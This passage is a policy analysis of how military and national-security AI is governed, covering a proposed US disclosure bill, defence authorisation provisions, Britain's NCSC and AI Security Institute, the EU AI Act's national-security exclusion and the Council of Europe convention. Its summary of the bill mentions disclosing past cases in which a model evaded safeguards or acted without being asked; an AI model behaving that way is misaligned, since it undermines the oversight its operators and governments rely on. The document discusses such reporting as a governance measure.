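Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would require some of these warnings. Vincent reported on their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 8 October 2026. It would cover companies with Defense Department AI deals worth at least $100 million, and the department would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. The companies would have to:

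- describe their security measures and who has access to their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training;
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them;
- report serious weaknesses or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material;
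- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

A seven-day deadline is long if an enemy might already know about a fault, but it is better than none. The rule on model behaviour is especially useful because it covers problems that don't involve theft or hacking. Which companies the rules cover depends largely on how contract value is measured, since a contract worth "up to" $200 million may pay far less. A small company whose only military product helps choose targets could also fall below the threshold.

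As Vincent describes it, the bill would require companies to report to the department. This would help the department supervise its suppliers more than it would help outsiders supervise the department. The bill does not appear to have advanced since October.

The defence authorisation bill has better prospects, because Congress passes one every year. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The Senate committee approved its own the same month, with rules on military AI and autonomous weapons. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate version has many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Travel restrictions are blunt, but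 officials may find them harder to ignore than a request for another report.

According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its version of the defense authorization bill by mid-October, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. No final version appears to have become law as of early December, so the AI provisions could still change or be dropped in negotiations between the two chambers.

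Outside groups want the final bill to go further. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for the bill to include robust guardrails that make the Defense Department protect safety and ethics and meet its legal obligations as it develops military AI. Nguyen also wants Congress to use defence and intelligence legislation to write into law the revised policy on autonomous weapons, NSPM-11's assurance and accountability measures, and its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. He also wants money for staff, computing and independent evaluation.

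Hegseth's monthly board can waive only requirements that are not in statute, so putting requirements in statute would prevent the board from waiving them. It would also give inspectors general and GAO a firm standard to audit against. Horowitz is less confident that a law would be enough, noting growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse. Supporters of the Banks–Gillibrand bill would have to reintroduce it in a Democratic-controlled Congress, and Trump could still veto it.

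## How other jurisdictions draw the line

Britain gave its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, much the same role that Congress denied the NSA in 1987. Since 2016 GCHQ has included the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises government, business and the public on computer security. The European Union and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member countries, have written general rules for AI that exclude national security and defence. None of these arrangements puts military and civilian AI under one set of safety rules.

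### A cyber centre inside GCHQ

*Organising a Government for Cyber* (Hannigan, 2019) reports that before the NCSC existed, about 15 British government bodies thought they had a key role in cyber security. Only GCHQ and a unit of MI5, the domestic security service, recruited and kept experts. The governor of the Bank of England complained that companies were getting advice from too many places. Hannigan was GCHQ's director at the time, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

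Ministers considered bringing the teams together under a coordinator, as Australia did at the time. Many departments preferred that because they would have kept control of their own areas. Ministers instead chose GCHQ because it had the experts and the secret intelligence about attackers, and Hannigan adds that allied intelligence agencies already trusted it with their data. GCHQ had doubts too. Its staff were used to working in secret, and many had regarded a job in information security as a step down.

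The founders of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made it more open than the rest of GCHQ, its parent intelligence agency. They put its headquarters in a new private office building in London, kept most of its work unclassified and had its experts explain their advice in public blogs. They also refused to make it a regulator because they feared companies would tell a regulator less. The Ministry of Defence kept responsibility for defending military networks, so Britain has not completely merged civilian and military security.

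Hannigan credits the centre with giving coherent advice and handling major incidents well, about 600 of them in its first year. Ciaran Martin, its first head, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (2021) that Britain had done well compared with other countries, mainly because the government had stopped leaving the problem to the market. Hannigan's successor at GCHQ, Jeremy Fleming, also thought ministers had made the right choice, according to Global Government Forum's *Preventing cyber crime is central to GCHQ’s mission, says chief* (2017).

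All three men had run GCHQ or the centre. The National Audit Office, which is independent of both, reported in 2019 that Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks had fallen from 5.3% to 2.2% in two years, and gave the NCSC some of the credit. Companies seem to value the centre too. *How much should the UK worry about cyberattacks* (LSE Blogs, 2025) reports that about 200 private-sector staff work there, paid by their employers.

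It is hard to tell how much of this success came from being inside GCHQ. Blocking fake emails does not require secret intelligence. The government was also spending £1.9 billion on cyber security over five years, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard's *Thursday 24th March 2016* (2016). An independent centre with the same money might have done as well, though it would have had to hire GCHQ's experts or train its own. Hannigan also admits that the NCSC had not yet convinced companies that it would release threat information quickly enough to be useful.

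### The conflict of interest

In Chatham House's *Take Cybersecurity Away From Spies* (2017), written after WannaCry, Emily Taylor called for the NCSC to become independent of GCHQ. She argued that the NCSC could not properly warn manufacturers about software flaws while "hoarding vulnerabilities for its boss, GCHQ". She also worried that staff who disliked the practice might leak secrets if nobody inside listened to them.

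GCHQ's interest in leaving flaws unfixed has probably grown since then. GCHQ is a partner in the National Cyber Force, which the government set up in 2020 to carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the National Cyber Force's *About us*.

But Taylor's "cannot" was too strong. In 2019 Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let a malicious program spread from computer to computer, as WannaCry had. By then GCHQ had published an outline of how it decides which flaws to disclose, and the NCSC's head chairs the committee that oversees those decisions. Outsiders still do not know how many flaws GCHQ keeps secret, so they cannot judge how often it puts the public's interest first.

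The United States has had this problem despite its separate civilian agencies, as the EternalBlue case shows. One advantage of the American arrangement is that officials from Commerce or Homeland Security can argue for disclosing a flaw without working for the director of the agency that wants to keep it secret.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain tests frontier AI models in a civilian office, the AI Security Institute, rather than in its intelligence agencies. The institute belonged to the science department until July 2026, when *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced its transfer to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. But an intelligence agency leads on Britain's civilian computer security. The United States has the reverse arrangement in both areas, with civilian bodies responsible for civilian computer security and the NSA given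 the leading role in testing frontier models.

Britain's AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Its move to the centre of government may put some pressure on its independence, because the prime minister's AI Taskforce also sits there and is supposed to find opportunities for growth as well as set strategy. Jade Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

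The AI Security Institute is a civilian body, but it works with the intelligence agencies. It and the NCSC are studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In 2025 the government said the institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the risks of frontier AI. The institute still publishes a good deal, including its December 2026 cyber test. It has also reported that leading open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That finding is directly relevant to the White House's framework, which reportedly leaves out open models.

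The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, a weakness that Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners.

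That is a sensible reason for a short delay if a model can break into government networks. But the request also let American security officials interrupt an outside check on American products. The administration reversed its decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed 17 days after the request became public.

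No public document appears to give the institute authority over military AI. It could test a commercial model that the British armed forces also use and warn the Ministry of Defence about a fault, but it could not order a commander to stop using the model. The ministry's own officials apply its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, so they judge their own systems much as American defence officials do. However, outsiders can read the main part of the directive, which the ministry published in November 2024.

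The government is considering new rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, through a cyber security bill meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. As described so far, the proposals would not give the institute any power over the armed forces.

### The European Union's exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It excludes AI systems insofar as they are marketed, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers a company that runs such a system for an army as well as the army itself. It also covers a system based outside the EU if people in the EU use its output only for these purposes.

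Despite the word "exclusively", a product that also has civilian uses can still be excluded from the Act. The words "in so far" mean that the same system can fall outside the Act for one purpose and inside it for another.

The American definition could exempt an entire immigration database that intelligence analysts occasionally search, while the AI Act would exempt only the analysts' searches.

The Act's explanatory text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* reproduces, deals with systems that change purpose or have more than one:

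- If somebody uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. The organisation using it must make sure it complies.
- If a supplier sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the supplier must comply with the Act. An army's own use of the system remains outside.
- If an army adopts a system that its maker sold for civilian purposes, the army's use is outside the Act.

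If a navy lent its image-recognition system to a rescue agency for two weeks to search for flood victims, the agency would have to check that the system met any requirements for that use. This could be difficult in an emergency, especially if the navy's test records were secret.

Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University objects in Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act leaves a gap for military AI entering civilian life* that the Act "does not explicitly address" systems with both civilian and military uses. The recital does address them, but he has a point, because a recital guides how a law is interpreted and cannot create duties on its own. He adds that some companies make both military AI and tools for the police, who have their own exemptions.

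The EU AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them for systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which can also evaluate the models itself. A company that sells one such model to both hospitals and an air force must meet these duties because of its civilian sales, but the air force's use of the model to suggest targets stays outside the Act. Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not models, so it is less clear whether the duties would apply to a model that a company built solely for an army.

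The Atlantic Council calls the boundary "porous" for such products. European armies can benefit from civilian tests of the models they buy, but the Act does not require them to share what their own tests find. If an air force found a dangerous fault in a model on a classified network, the developer might never hear of it and so could not report it to the AI Office.

### How far member states can stretch it

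A government could avoid the AI Act by describing a borderline system as a national security system. Because the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, the government could argue that the EU has no authority to decide whether face recognition at a protest protects the country or only helps the police.

The Court of Justice of the EU had limited this kind of argument before the Act. In two 2020 judgments, in cases brought by Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net, it held that a state cannot escape EU law simply by saying that a measure protects national security. Both cases concerned governments that made telecommunications companies keep or hand over customers' data. The court also described national security fairly narrowly, as protection against threats such as terrorism that could seriously destabilise a country, which excludes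 ordinary crime.

*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) argues that Article 2(3) departs from this case law, and that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. The court treated the telecommunications companies' own handling of data as subject to EU law, whereas the Act's exclusion applies no matter who carries out the work. The article also predicts that other laws will limit the exclusion, and says a future judgment could bring the Act back into line with the earlier judgments. The court does not yet appear to have decided a case on Article 2(3).

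The word "exclusively" gives challengers a good argument. If police used the face recognition system from the protest to look for shoplifters the next day, that second use would come under the Act whatever the government called the first. But challengers would need to learn about the second use, and the Act does not require a public list of the systems that governments exclude.

The EU's reasons for the exclusion also vary in strength. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) quotes an earlier draft in which the EU's governments argued that public international law was a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That is a fair reason to exclude a missile but not a domestic watch list, since the laws of war do not govern who may board a plane. For national security, the final Act relies on member states' sole responsibility and on operational needs. Sole responsibility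 establishes who may write the rules but does not ensure that the rules will be good.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits countries to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. Countries also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. A country could choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies anyway.

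The condition mostly repeats obligations that countries already have, but in Europe a court can enforce some of them. In 2021, almost eight years after the applicants brought their case, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that GCHQ's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. The United States is not subject to any similar court.

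The convention is not yet in force, as far as public records show. The EU became the first to ratify it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Albania's signature a month later brought the total to 21 signatories, including the United States and the rest of the G7. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, which the EU is not. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four qualifying countries ratified it in December 2026, it would not apply until April 2027.

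### The four arrangements compared

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | OMB for civilian AI; CNSS and OMB for AI in national security systems | Government departments, with the Ministry of Defence writing its own | The EU for civilian uses; member states for excluded ones | Each country, within the convention |
| Who tests | Agencies test their own systems; the NSA leads on frontier models and CAISI also tests them | The AI Security Institute tests frontier models if developers agree | Developers, though the AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models | The convention creates no testing body |
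| What is excluded | National security systems, and intelligence agencies from the high-impact requirements | No general AI law exists, but the institute has no apparent authority over military AI | Uses that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | National defence, and national security if a country chooses |
| What is published | Civilian inventories and waiver summaries, but not the frontier model framework | Many of the institute's test results and the main military AI directive | The rules, and a register of many high-risk systems once those duties apply | The convention; countries will report on their compliance once it is in force |

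All four leave military AI largely to defence authorities. This lends only limited support to the American division, because the two European organisations had little choice. The EU has no general power over its members' national security, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence. Congress can legislate for both the Department of Agriculture and the NSA, so it would have to justify separate rules on grounds other than a lack of legal power.

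The NCSC is good evidence that an intelligence agency can advise the public on computer security without losing the cooperation of business. It is much weaker evidence about AI safety, which was not part of its original job. The model would also be hard to transfer to the United States, because GCHQ is a civilian agency that answers to the foreign secretary, while the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. Military control was a large part of the objection in 1987. Moving CISA into the NSA might speed up warnings, but it would also remove a civilian agency from decisions about which flaws to disclose.

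The EU's test would be easier for Congress to adopt, because it would not require moving any agency. Under that test, a State Department AI system that recommended which visa applicants to refuse would no longer be exempt just because it ran on a classified network. The department might argue that all visa screening protects national security, so Congress would also need to say who decides. It is not yet clear how well the test works in Europe, since most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect.

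Nobody can compare how safe military AI is under these arrangements, because none of these governments publishes error rates or a full record of incidents. Differences in scale would complicate the comparison even if they did, because the United States uses AI in more military operations than Britain. Most of the leading developers are also based in the United States, which is why a request from the US government could leave British testers without a model to test.
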